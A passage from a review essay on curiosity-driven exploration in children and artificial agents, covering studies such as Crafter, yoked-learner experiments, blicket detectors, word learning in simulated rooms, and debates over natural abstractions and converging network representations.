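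That is evidence that people notice their own learning progress, but not that most of them seek it. On a common scale, these players' average weight on learning progress was only 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.64, so many must have tended to avoid families where they were improving. Overall, the players chose the easiest family most often, on 33% of turns.

Ten and colleagues told another 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families. These players spent 37% of their turns on the random family, the only one with nothing to learn. This resembles the noisy TV problem, although the players could not have known that the family had no rule. Across both groups, 64% of the players guided mainly by learning progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose whatever they were getting wrong.

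In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues similarly found that people were more likely to stay with a sequence of events while they were getting better at predicting it, but that novelty also influenced which sequence they tried next.

The brain may treat novelty and surprise differently. In a repeating sequence such as AAAB, B is rarer than A but just as predictable to someone who knows the pattern. Modirshanechi and colleagues report that new things activate dopamine neurons, which also respond to rewards such as food, but that there is little direct evidence that surprise alone activates them. In one experiment, mice reacted to rare smells without activation of these neurons.

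People also seem to seek control. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed how 29,493 people played Little Alchemy 2. Players start with four elements and combine them to create up to 720 others, such as clay from stone and mud. They tended to make elements that would allow more combinations later, which the researchers interpret as seeking empowerment.

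But a player who has never made clay in the game can still guess that it will be useful, because people make so many things from clay. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* (Brändle, Kessler and colleagues, 2024) points out that different experiences and assumptions might also explain why children in earlier experiments were more likely than adults to seek out uncertainty, even if children and adults want the same things.

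*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen et al., 2025) argues that seeking empowerment and learning about causes go together, because a cause is something a person could change in order to change something else. An infant who finds that moving a stick moves whatever it touches can later use the stick to pull a toy closer. In the paper's experiment, children and adults with a goal preferred machines they could control. When they were only choosing what to play with, both groups shifted towards a machine that behaved at random. So people may seek control when they have a goal and unpredictability when they don't, and no single formula for empowerment or surprise would produce both choices.

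### Children in an agent's maze

Most of these experiments tested people on tasks that no curious agent had tried. To compare children and agents directly, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Exploration*, gave four- and five-year-olds mazes from DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional environment for training agents. The children used a controller with the same four movements an agent would have. The researchers first asked them just to explore, then to find a "gummy" in a maze with the same layout.

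Early results suggested that exploring the maze helped children find the gummy. Children who had covered about 22% of the maze took an average of 95 steps, compared with 89 for those who had covered about 44% and 66 for those who had covered up to 71%. But children who were good with the controller might have covered more ground and also found the gummy sooner. When the researchers blocked the most direct route to the gummy, the amount a child had explored no longer predicted how many steps they needed.

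The only agent in the results was a fixed rule, depth-first search, which follows a path to its end and then returns to the most recent junction with an untried branch. Where children had a choice of paths, their moves were consistent with this rule 90% of the time when exploring freely and 96% of the time when looking for the gummy. Kosoy and colleagues expected most trained agents to be less systematic, because such agents usually have to find an interesting place by chance before a reward can lead them back to it. They did not report results from any trained agent.

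In a second experiment, with children aged four to six, a trail of apples led some of them to the goal. In the early data, these children explored less than the others, as the researchers had expected, but did no worse when the usual route was blocked. The researchers had expected that these children, like an agent, would struggle then.

### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both trained agents and people in Crafter, a simple Minecraft-like game in which players gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters. Many achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal. Players who die start again on a new map with nothing.

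The researchers analysed the play of 26 children, aged 8 to 12, and 24 adults. They had also recruited younger children, but many of them found the game too hard. None of the participants had seen Crafter before, and there was no stated goal or visible score. Everyone could play for up to 20 minutes or stop sooner. On average, the children took over 1,300 actions and the adults over 2,700.

The team trained three kinds of agent, 13 of each. The first received an entropy-based reward for experiencing a wide range of situations. The second received a novelty reward, intended to encourage information gain, that was largest where familiar situations gave way to new ones. The third received rewards for the game's achievements and for staying healthy. Each agent trained for a million steps, or about 56 hours of play at the speed of the human games.

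Lidayan and colleagues scored children, adults and agents on five measures: the proportion of achievements reached in an average life, the proportion reached over all lives, how broadly they progressed through the achievements, how deeply they progressed, and how much of the map they covered. Adults beat both kinds of curious agent on all five. Agents rewarded for achievements did better than children and about as well as adults on the average number of achievements per life.

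The agents came closer to matching the children than the adults. Agents with the novelty reward roughly matched the children on every score except how much of the map they covered. Agents with the entropy reward did worse than the children on every score except breadth. The children might have done better if they had played longer, since many stopped early, including some who were progressing very quickly.

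Agents also needed more than 100 times as many interactions with the game as people did to reach similar scores, according to *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, an earlier version of the study (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025). This difference could come from people's knowledge or how quickly they learn, as well as from what motivates them.

### Can the players' behaviour reveal their motives?

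The researchers calculated how much entropy, information gain and empowerment each player had achieved, to find out what might have driven them. The 2025 version reported that people's progress in the game was related to entropy and empowerment but not to information gain. The 2026 version revised this, reporting that adults who made more progress scored higher on all three measures, while children who made more progress scored higher only on entropy and empowerment.

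The result for children is hard to interpret because the study measured information gain by counting attempts. If a player had tried an action *N* times in a given situation, the total information from it was log(1 + *N*). The first attempt added 1 bit and the second about 0.58, whether or not anything happened. A child who tried to make a sword while facing a tree, then water, then a stone would get credit each time, even if all three attempts failed. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children tried as many things as adults but were worse at guessing which would work. So a child's progress could be unrelated to this measure even if the child was trying to learn.

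The links with entropy and empowerment are weaker evidence about motives than they seem, because the measures overlap with progress in the game. The researchers described a player's situation by what the player was facing and carrying, and any recent improvement in health, food, water or energy. A player who collects wood and makes a pickaxe enters new situations, which tends to raise entropy, and does so through actions with reliable effects, which tends to raise measured empowerment, so someone who only wanted to build a good pickaxe would score well on both.

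Agents rewarded for novelty achieved more empowerment than the children, although their reward did not depend on control. A high empowerment score therefore doesn't prove that a player was seeking empowerment. The researchers did not train any agents to seek it, because calculating empowerment takes too much computation in a game of this size.

How the researchers described the situation also mattered. Agents rewarded for entropy scored lower on entropy than the other trained agents. They were rewarded for variety in everything they observed, which could include trivial differences such as the positions of nearby trees. The researchers, however, measured variety in a short summary of the situation. A different summary might have changed how the people compared with the agents, or which measures were related to their progress.

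In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that an agent might explore better if it sought variety at first and control later. This is a reasonable idea to try, but the same pattern would appear in anyone who ran out of new situations before running out of things to make.

### Children who talk to themselves

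Some players talked to themselves as they explored. Children averaged about 16 words a minute and adults about 8, though many players said nothing. The researchers used a language model to identify which remarks were goals, such as "I need meat!", and which were questions. Goals made up 21% of the children's remarks and 10% of the adults', while questions made up 12% to 13% in both groups.

Children who voiced goals more often averaged more achievements per life, with a correlation of 0.8. The researchers found no such relationship for questions or for adults' goals. But only ten children spoke often enough to be included, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.95. The researchers also examined several relationships without adjusting for the chance that one would look strong by accident.

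Saying a goal aloud might help a child concentrate on it, as psychologists since Lev Vygotsky have suggested. Alternatively, children who were more absorbed in the game might have talked about it more and played it better. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking some randomly chosen children to say what they were trying to do.

If goals do matter, they also complicate the measurements. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, describe two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other trying to win a race. The skiers notice different things, consider different actions and find different outcomes rewarding. Likewise, a child looking for meat and a child looking for stone may see different possibilities in the same part of Crafter, but the entropy and empowerment measures describe that place the same way for both.

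### Is the difference in drive or in knowledge?

The adults did better than the curious agents, which Lidayan and colleagues take as a sign that people have more effective intrinsic motivation. But the adults also knew much more. They could guess from experience that trees are a source of wood, and a tutorial video had explained what each button did. The agents received labels for the objects around them, so they did not have to learn to recognise a tree, but the labels did not indicate what a tree was for.

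Experience with similar games is a less likely explanation. Although 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, the researchers found that this made no large difference to how well people did. With so few people, they could have missed a moderate effect. Even people who had never played Minecraft knew about trees, water and tools. In experiments by Dubey and colleagues, adults played far worse when plain blocks replaced familiar objects, which suggests that such knowledge can matter a great deal.

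There is some evidence that the reward matters too. The agents rewarded for achievements matched the adults on one score, even though they also began with no knowledge of the game. But the researchers had chosen which achievements to reward, and this guided the agents toward the changes in the game that were worth pursuing. A person's knowledge provides this guidance, among other things. The 2025 version also argues that knowledge is useless to an agent without an objective. That is true, but two players with the same objective can still explore very differently if one knows more.

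A comparison that separated the explanations would change people's knowledge, the agents' knowledge and the agents' reward one at a time. If only one explanation were right, the results should look like this:

| Change | If the drive explains the gap | If knowledge explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| People play with meaningless symbols, unlabelled buttons and unfamiliar rules | Adults keep most of their lead | Adults lose most of their lead |
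| Agents first learn what common objects do, then explore with the same reward | The gap remains | The gap shrinks |
| Agents start from nothing with a better exploration reward | The gap shrinks | The gap remains |

The answer might be a mixture, because knowledge changes what a drive rewards. Researchers would also need to test agents with several training methods, since all the trained agents in Crafter used the same one and its slow learning may explain part of the gap. To identify a person's drive, they would need situations where the candidate drives favour different choices, such as choosing between a machine the player can control and one with a hidden rule to discover.

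The 2026 version of the Crafter study partly addressed this by giving the agents labelled objects and checking the effect of Minecraft experience. But it did not vary how much information the agents had while keeping their reward the same, or disguise the game for people.

Even in a disguised game, people would have their most general expectations, such as that objects persist and similar things behave alike. Agents built on language models, like those on the simulated island, wouldn't settle the question either, because their knowledge and curiosity come from human writing.

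## Does experience the learner chooses for itself teach humanlike biases?

A machine that explored exactly as a child does would still have to learn something humanlike from what it found. Experiments often test two claims about how this could happen at the same time. The first is that rich first-person experience teaches everyday biases, regardless of who chose the experience. The second is that choosing the experience gives the learner an advantage it would not get from the same data alone.

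Suppose a toddler spends a morning dropping spoons, cups and crusts from a high chair. If only the first claim is true, a machine could learn as much from a good recording as the toddler did from dropping things. A drive to explore would then be one way to collect data, and engineers might find a cheaper one. If the second claim is also true, the machine would have to drop some things itself.

### One stream of experience, two learners

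Researchers can separate the claims with a yoked design, in which one learner chooses what to do and another receives the same data without choosing. If the passive learner does worse, the data alone can't explain the difference.

The best-known example is a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and a mechanism carried the other along with it, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a surface with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had been carried showed no sign that they could.

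Riding might have made the kittens generally less responsive to what they saw. To check, Held and Hein's group had kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens later passed the test with the walking eye but failed it with the riding eye. But other researchers had trouble replicating the carousel result, and in 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that passive kittens did worse because they paid less attention. Passive kittens that watched toy cars race around a track learned to judge depth without walking.

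Attention is easier to rule out with machines, because a program that trains on every image it receives can't lose interest in this way. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paired two programs learning to play Atari games. Both had the same architecture and trained on the same data in the same order, but only the active program's play produced that data. Their only other difference was their random starting settings. Across 57 games, the passive program generally failed to learn to play well from data that was good enough for the active one.

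The researchers then tried a version that should have been easier. They trained one program, copied it, and let the original keep playing without learning any more. The copy started with the same skill and trained on the original's games, so it learned from examples of its own best play. In all but the easiest games, the copy quickly got worse.

Ostrovski and colleagues trace the problem mainly to actions that appear rarely in the data. Each program estimates how much reward every action will bring, and its estimate for a rare action may be far too high. The active program soon tries that action, gets less reward than it estimated, and corrects the mistake, but the passive program can't try it, so its mistake goes uncorrected. More training on the same data made the passive program worse, while more randomness in the active program's play narrowed the gap. The gap shrank substantially when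 10% to 20% of the passive program's training data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%.

This supports a limited form of the second claim. The active program benefited because its data included tests of its own mistakes, while a passive learner's data includes tests of another learner's mistakes. The study also measured only how well the programs played, and a passive learner might choose actions badly but still have learned how objects behave. In one test, training the passive program to copy the active program's estimates directly closed most of the gap between them.

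Acting also helps a learner find causes. Lange and Kording point out that more observations can't always reveal them. A passive learner can still learn from someone else's experiment if the data records what that person did, but a video of a kitchen might not show who touched the light switch. So an experimenter who compares a curious agent with a network that watches videos has changed both who chose the actions and whether the learner knows what they were.

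### A curious agent that took up objects

Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, put an agent with no task in a simulated room ten metres square that held one or two objects, such as cones and cylinders. The agent could turn, move, and push or twist any object in view and within two metres.

The agent's world model used a sequence of images to predict which action the agent had taken. A second network, the self-model, learned to predict how large the world model's errors would be after each possible action. The agent favoured actions with large predicted errors, so in a sense it sought surprise.

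At first the agent mostly moved itself around, and the world model's errors fell as it learned to recognise the effects of those movements. The errors rose again when the agent started approaching objects and pushing them. With two objects in the room and a self-model that predicted 40 steps ahead, the agent later brought the objects together and played with both. Nobody had programmed this order, although it was partly to be expected that the agent's own movements would come first, since it could practise them at every step and rarely met an object by chance.

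To test what the network had learned to recognize, the researchers then froze it and trained a simple classifier on its internal signals to identify which of the 16 shapes was in view.

| How the agent chose actions | Share of frames with an object in reach | Shapes recognised correctly |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| Seeking errors in predicting what it would see next | 12.8% | 18.7% |
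| Seeking errors in working out its own action | 61.1% | 28.5% |

Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The most curious agent was also better at locating objects and at working out what force it had applied to them. It had lost almost none of its ability to predict its own movements, even though it spent much less time on them.

This is good evidence that a drive can lead an agent to useful experience. But the agent that acted at random had an object within reach in only one frame out of 250, so it had hardly any chance to learn what objects look like up close. Haber and colleagues did not train another network on the curious agent's recorded experience. If they had, and it had recognised shapes equally well, that would have shown that the benefit came entirely from the data. This explanation is plausible because recognition improved with time spent near objects.

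Recognising a cone also differs from expecting it to persist behind a screen or stop when it hits a wall. The experiment tested neither expectation.

### Working out how a machine works

Overhypotheses about causes are closer to what the proposal needs. Psychologists study them with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts the right blocks, called blickets, on it. One blicket is enough to light the machine under a disjunctive rule, while a conjunctive rule requires at least two. A child who learns that machines can follow either rule can use that knowledge on a new machine with new blocks.

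With three blocks, there are seven possible sets of blickets under the disjunctive rule and four under the conjunctive rule, or 11 possibilities in total. If these are equally likely, testing a single block provides about 0.95 bits of information, because it would light the machine in 4 of the 11 cases. Testing a pair provides about 0.85 bits, because it would light the machine in 8 cases. Testing all three together provides none, because they would light it in every case. A learner rewarded only for turning on the light could put all three blocks on every time and never find out how the machine works.

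Finding the right answer among 11 takes about 3.46 bits of information, and each test provides at most one. The best possible strategy needs 3.55 tests on average. A learner that always picks the test with the highest immediate information gain needs 3.72 tests.

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a virtual version of this machine to 85 children aged four and five at a science museum. Each child first watched a video of two other machines. The video showed some children that one machine was disjunctive and the other conjunctive, but left the rules unclear for the rest. The children then explored a third machine for as long as they liked.

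On average, children in every group made the machine light up within 25 seconds but kept experimenting until about three minutes had passed. Of those who had seen both rules, 71% tried enough combinations to determine the rule and which objects were blickets, compared with only 32% of the others. The two idealised strategies always produced enough evidence, and in fewer tests.

The children may have been testing ideas that the strategies did not cover. About two-thirds tried the same blocks in a different order, and nearly a fifth checked whether the machine would light up with nothing on it. Some repeated a test, perhaps to see whether the machine was reliable. These are sensible tests of an unfamiliar machine, and they suggest that the children's existing beliefs about machines guided their exploration.

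So in this study an overhypothesis improved exploration, which is almost the reverse of exploration teaching an overhypothesis. The children saw the evidence for the two rules in a video that adults had made. When Kosoy and colleagues asked them which blocks were blickets, the children answered better than chance. But the researchers did not ask them to choose between the two rules, and had no yoked group of children who watched someone else's tests. Choosing the evidence themselves may help children learn this kind of bias, but they can learn it without choosing. Earlier experiments show that children can learn these overhypotheses when an adult chooses all the evidence, and that they learn the less usual conjunctive rule better than adults do.

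### The same machine for artificial agents

In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022), reinforcement learning agents explored a simplified version of the machine. They received symbols instead of pictures, so they did not have to learn to see the blocks. Each agent could choose when to start a quiz about each block, gaining one point for a right answer and losing one for a wrong answer. The agents received no intrinsic reward.

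After training on as many as 120,000 rounds, agents with a memory did well on arrangements they had practised but badly on ones the researchers had held back. They could quickly tell a disjunctive machine from a conjunctive one, but they couldn't work out which blocks were blickets. The researchers suspect the agents had memorised patterns, though they note there may have been too few arrangements for the agents to learn anything more general.

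Another program learned only from recorded play. It averaged only 0.16 points out of 3 when trained on recordings of agents that acted at random, because those agents often started the quiz almost immediately. When the researchers made the random agents explore for at least 15 steps before starting the quiz, the program trained on their recordings averaged 2.37. Training on recordings of two agents that had learned to seek points produced averages of only 0.14 and 0.26.

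In this case, a passive learner did well with enough data, even though nobody had chosen the data carefully. Three blocks allow only eight combinations, counting the empty machine, and fifteen random tests would cover about seven of them on average if each were equally likely. In Haber and colleagues' room, which is much more like a kitchen than the blicket machine is, random behaviour almost never led to an object. A drive to explore should therefore matter more in a large world, where random actions miss most of what there is to learn.

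### Words in a simulated room

The shape bias has appeared in artificial agents, but they learned it from words that someone else chose. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) placed an agent in a room with two objects, gave it one word, and rewarded it for bumping into the object the word named. During training, a made-up word such as "dax" always referred to a black pencil, and the agent saw nothing else that was black or a pencil. The researchers then offered it a blue pencil and a black fork to see which one it treated as a dax.

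Agents that had learned eight colour words and no shape words chose by colour. Agents that had learned eight of each also chose by colour, probably because colour is directly available in the pixels and shape has to be worked out. Only agents that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words showed a clear shape bias. All the agents had moved around and looked at objects from different sides, but that experience wasn't enough to produce a humanlike bias, which depended on the balance of colour and shape words they had learned.

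This fits what Smith and colleagues found with toddlers, who also needed the right names to learn the shape bias. A network can learn the bias without moving. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) reports that simple image networks acquired it from a small number of categories and examples. As with toddlers, the growth of the bias in these networks was closely tied to vocabulary growth.

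First-person experience did make a difference in a later study. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether agents could combine familiar words in new ways, as a child who knows "lift the cup" and "find the helicopter" can lift a helicopter when asked. Their agents did this with near-perfect accuracy in a simulated three-dimensional room.

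The researchers then gave agents the same kind of task in different worlds. The agents learned to put some objects on a bed, and then had to put other objects there that they had only practised lifting. They succeeded 63% of the time in the three-dimensional room and 40% of the time in a flat grid seen from above. When the researchers made the grid view smaller and kept it centred on the agent, success rose to 60%. This first-person view therefore accounted for most of the difference, even though it made the original task harder to learn.

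The number of words mattered too. Agents learned instructions such as "find something that is not a box", then received the same kind of instruction about objects that had never appeared with "not" during training. With two objects to choose from, guessing would be right half the time.

| Objects used to teach "not" | Correct with other objects |
|---|---|
| 6 | 40% |
| 40 | 60% |
| 100 | 78% |

With only six objects, the agents did worse than chance, so they often went to the object they should have avoided. They generalised better with wider experience, even though their architecture stayed the same. These results support the claim that rich first-person experience makes generalisation more humanlike, but they provide no evidence about an exploration drive, because the agents earned rewards only for following instructions.

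### Recordings from a child's point of view

Video from cameras on infants' heads offers a more realistic test of what experience alone can teach. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, with transcripts of what people said. The network learned to match images with words heard at the same time. Given a word and four pictures, it could then pick the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

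Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on about 200 hours of video from one child's perspective, without words. On a range of visual tests, their best networks reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The child-trained networks learned broad categories and could locate objects to some extent.

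This is a kind of yoked experiment in which a child is the active learner and a network is the passive one. But the two differ in so many other ways that a gap in their performance wouldn't show the value of choosing. The network receives a small fraction of what the child saw and no record of the child's intentions or muscle movements. *The BabyView Dataset* (Long and colleagues, 2024) provides several hundred hours of sharper video from many children. Networks improved as they trained on more of it, but they still did worse than networks trained on datasets that people had curated for training.

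A child's experience has an order that random clips lack. Karmazyn-Raz and Smith (2023), in *Sampling statistics are like story creation*, watched toddlers with an average age of 21 months play with a parent for ten minutes in a room full of toys. The toddlers gave most of their attention to a few toys and tended to play with any one toy in bursts. The order in which they played with the toys also formed a connected network rather than a series of unrelated choices. That pattern might help a learner that needs repeated samples from the same kind of thing, as the learner with the bags of marbles did. Since parents took part in the play, the pattern can't be credited to the toddlers' curiosity alone.

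Networks can also learn what to expect of objects by watching videos. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido and colleagues (2025) showed networks possible and impossible events, much as Baillargeon and colleagues had done with infants. Networks that had learned to predict missing parts of videos in an abstract internal description, instead of pixel by pixel, made larger prediction errors when objects vanished or changed shape. Even those trained on only a week of video did better than chance. Networks that predicted pixels did little better than chance.

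A network can learn from video to expect objects to persist, without ever touching one. This is strong evidence against the idea that a learner must choose its own experience to acquire this bias. What the network has to predict also matters a lot, since some networks learned much less than others from the same kind of video. It is still unclear whether a machine could use the expectation to act. Two-year-olds look for a ball in the wrong place even though they seemed to understand solid objects as infants, and a machine could have just as much trouble using what it has learned.

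### Turning curiosity up and down

*Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing the whole proposal. The researchers simulated a robot with two wheels and an arm, and gave it commands such as "push left the green pole". Six verbs, six colours and five objects made 180 possible commands. The robot practised 60 of them, and the researchers tested it on the other 120.

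The robots earned one reward for carrying out commands and another for varied movement. Some also had a curiosity reward, which measured how much each observation changed the robot's estimate of its current situation. The researchers varied only this reward. After 60,000 rounds of training, the most curious robots carried out 85.1% of the commands they had not practised, compared with 41% for robots without curiosity. Robots with intermediate curiosity fell in between.

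The researchers then trained the robots without curiosity for twice as long, and those robots' success rate reached 80.8%. So curiosity roughly halved the training needed, but robots without it could still learn to generalise with more training. The range of commands had a larger effect. When there were only 48 possible commands and the robots again practised a third of them, even the most curious robots succeeded on just 29% of the rest.

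The experiment also had a tutor that named each goal the robot achieved, even by accident. The most curious robots got an extra reward when the tutor said something they hadn't predicted. A robot that tried more things would have heard more descriptions of its own actions, and those descriptions may explain much of its advantage. Tinker and colleagues didn't include a yoked robot that received a curious robot's experience, so their results don't separate the benefit of choosing from the benefit of better data.

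The robots did develop in some childlike ways. They succeeded first on the commands they had practised and only later on new combinations. When the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, nine out of ten robots got those commands right at first, then got worse as they applied the general rule, and then improved again. Children do something similar when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. But the researchers did not compare robots with and without curiosity on these exceptions, so there is no evidence that curiosity caused this pattern.

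### Which biases have appeared, and the missing experiment

Several humanlike expectations have appeared in machines, but most of them came from experience that someone else had arranged.

| What the machine learned | What trained it | Who chose the experience |
|---|---|---|
| New nouns follow shape (Hill and colleagues) | Reward for finding the named object | Designers chose the words and objects |
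| Familiar words combine in new ways (Hill and colleagues) | Reward for following instructions | Designers chose the instructions |
| Objects persist (Garrido and colleagues) | Predicting missing parts of videos | The people who made the videos |
| Machines follow one of two causal rules (Kosoy and colleagues) | Points in a quiz | The agent, with no exploration drive |
| What objects look like (Haber and colleagues) | Working out its own actions | The agent, by seeking its own errors |
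| Familiar words combine in new ways (Tinker and colleagues) | Reward for commands, plus curiosity | The robot, with commands and comments from a tutor |

None of these experiments both changed only the drive and tested for one of the everyday biases that psychologists have found in children. Keller and colleagues changed only the drive, but they measured how well agents performed tasks. Tinker and colleagues measured a humanlike form of generalisation, but their robots also had commands, rewards for obeying them and a tutor. No agent in the table learned to expect people to pursue goals.

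The missing experiment would start with several copies of one untrained agent, all with the same architecture and starting settings. They would live in a simulated home with many kinds of object, more than one of each kind, and people who talk and pursue goals of their own. Each copy would have the same amount of experience and no task:

- One copy would explore with an intrinsic reward.
- A second would act at random.
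- A third would receive everything the first saw and did, in the same order.
- A fourth would receive the same images without any record of the actions.

The researchers would then stop all training and test each agent's world model the way psychologists test infants. Would it predict that a screen will stop when it reaches a hidden box? After a person has repeatedly reached for a bear, would it predict that she will reach for the bear again after the bear moves? If a speaker calls one object a "dax", which other object would it predict she will call a "dax"? Tests of prediction would be fairer to the passive agents than tests of action, because Ostrovski and colleagues found that passive learners can choose actions badly for reasons that have little to do with what they know about objects.

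If the exploring agent did better than the agent that acted at random, the drive to explore would have helped. If the agent that received the explorer's recorded experience did as well as the explorer, the benefit would have come from the data, and engineers could share one explorer's recordings among many machines. If it did worse than the explorer, choosing the actions would itself have mattered. A gap between the two passive agents would show how much it helps to know which actions caused which changes.

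All four agents might also learn to predict the home very accurately and still call a fork a dax because it is black. Hill and colleagues' agents made that kind of choice even after learning as many shape words as colour words. If all four agents did the same, a better drive might not help, and the researchers would have to change either what people in the home said or the network that learned from it.

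## Would a different kind of machine learn the same biases from the same world?

The choice of network might matter little if the world is orderly enough to lead any good predictor to the same concepts. But a learner's design might shape its conclusions so strongly that only something quite like a child would develop a child's expectations.

### Concepts that any good predictor might need

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the world contains short summaries that are useful for prediction, that many human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of minds will come to use them. Temperature is the standard example. Nobody can track every molecule of air in a closed room, but predicting the air in one corner from the air in another requires little more than knowing its temperature.

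Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ.
- *X*₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is *X*₂ alone.

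Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. Once Alice knows the temperature, she can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one corner from those in the other, and a thermometer gives the same reading in either corner.

Bob can use any variable that also makes the two corners independent. It must then account for everything the corners have in common, including the temperature. So anyone who knew its value could in principle calculate the temperature, even if Bob had no word for temperature. Only natural variables are guaranteed to be translatable in this way. For example, Bob might use a complete description of one corner as his variable, and Alice's concept would then be translatable only if that corner alone revealed it.

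The theorem also tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with the same coin. The two results usually match unless the coin is nearly fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

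Not every pair of things has a natural variable, and the theorem puts no limit on how complicated the translation can be. More importantly for an exploring machine, the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions. Two learners who have watched the same four objects fall but disagree about the red cup don't meet that condition. The theorem gives conditions under which learners who already generalise alike must have translatable concepts, so we can't use it to predict whether they will generalise alike.

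### How similar are the representations in different networks?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that different networks' representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They expect this because few representations can serve many tasks at once, because larger networks are better able to find the best one, and because networks tend towards simple solutions.

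They also analyse an idealised learner that judges two events similar if they tend to occur together. Apart from a constant, the similarity of *a* and *b* is

log₂ [P(*a* | *b*) / P(*a*)]

If cups appear in 1% of all scenes but in 10% of scenes with a saucer, the value for cups and saucers is log₂ 10, or about 3.3. A learner that saw only pictures would get the same value as one that read only captions if every event had a unique picture and a unique caption. Real pictures and captions don't correspond to events this exactly, but colour gives the idea some support. Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive, both from which colours occur together in photographs and from language models.

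Huh and colleagues compared real networks using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly, and the ten whose captions a language model represented most similarly. The score is the average proportion of pictures that appear in both sets. With 1,024 pictures, chance would give about 0.01. Better language models matched vision networks more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. The researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

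Some of the apparent convergence may come from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that some measures give wider networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and keep the best score, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, recorded how high the scores rose by chance, and counted only the similarity above that level.

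After this correction, the correlation between language ability and a standard measure of the representations' overall arrangement fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks' representations are becoming more alike in which things are neighbours, but not in how far apart things are.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a picture of a car may have few close matches. Among millions, a vision network might find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for agreement between vision and language models on ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to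 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Longer captions helped, but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think these studies disagree partly because they measure different things. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of millions than in one of 1,024, so the larger test requires finer agreement. They also show that correcting a best-of-all-layers score can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers, the overall arrangement still became more similar as language models grew. It is therefore still unclear whether networks are converging on the same overall arrangement.

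Coarse agreement could be enough to give a machine the concept of a cup. But these tests used pictures and captions that people made, so the networks may be converging on a human view of the world as much as on the world itself. The tests also compared networks that did not act. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied convergence in models that predict the effects of actions, the kind of model an exploring agent would need.

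### Similar worlds or similar learners?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners arrive at the same concepts almost entirely because the learners are alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) offers some evidence for this. Untrained language models with random settings had a similarity score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure can be inflated, so the exact figures may not mean much. But if learning about a shared world were the main source of similarity, training should have raised the score.

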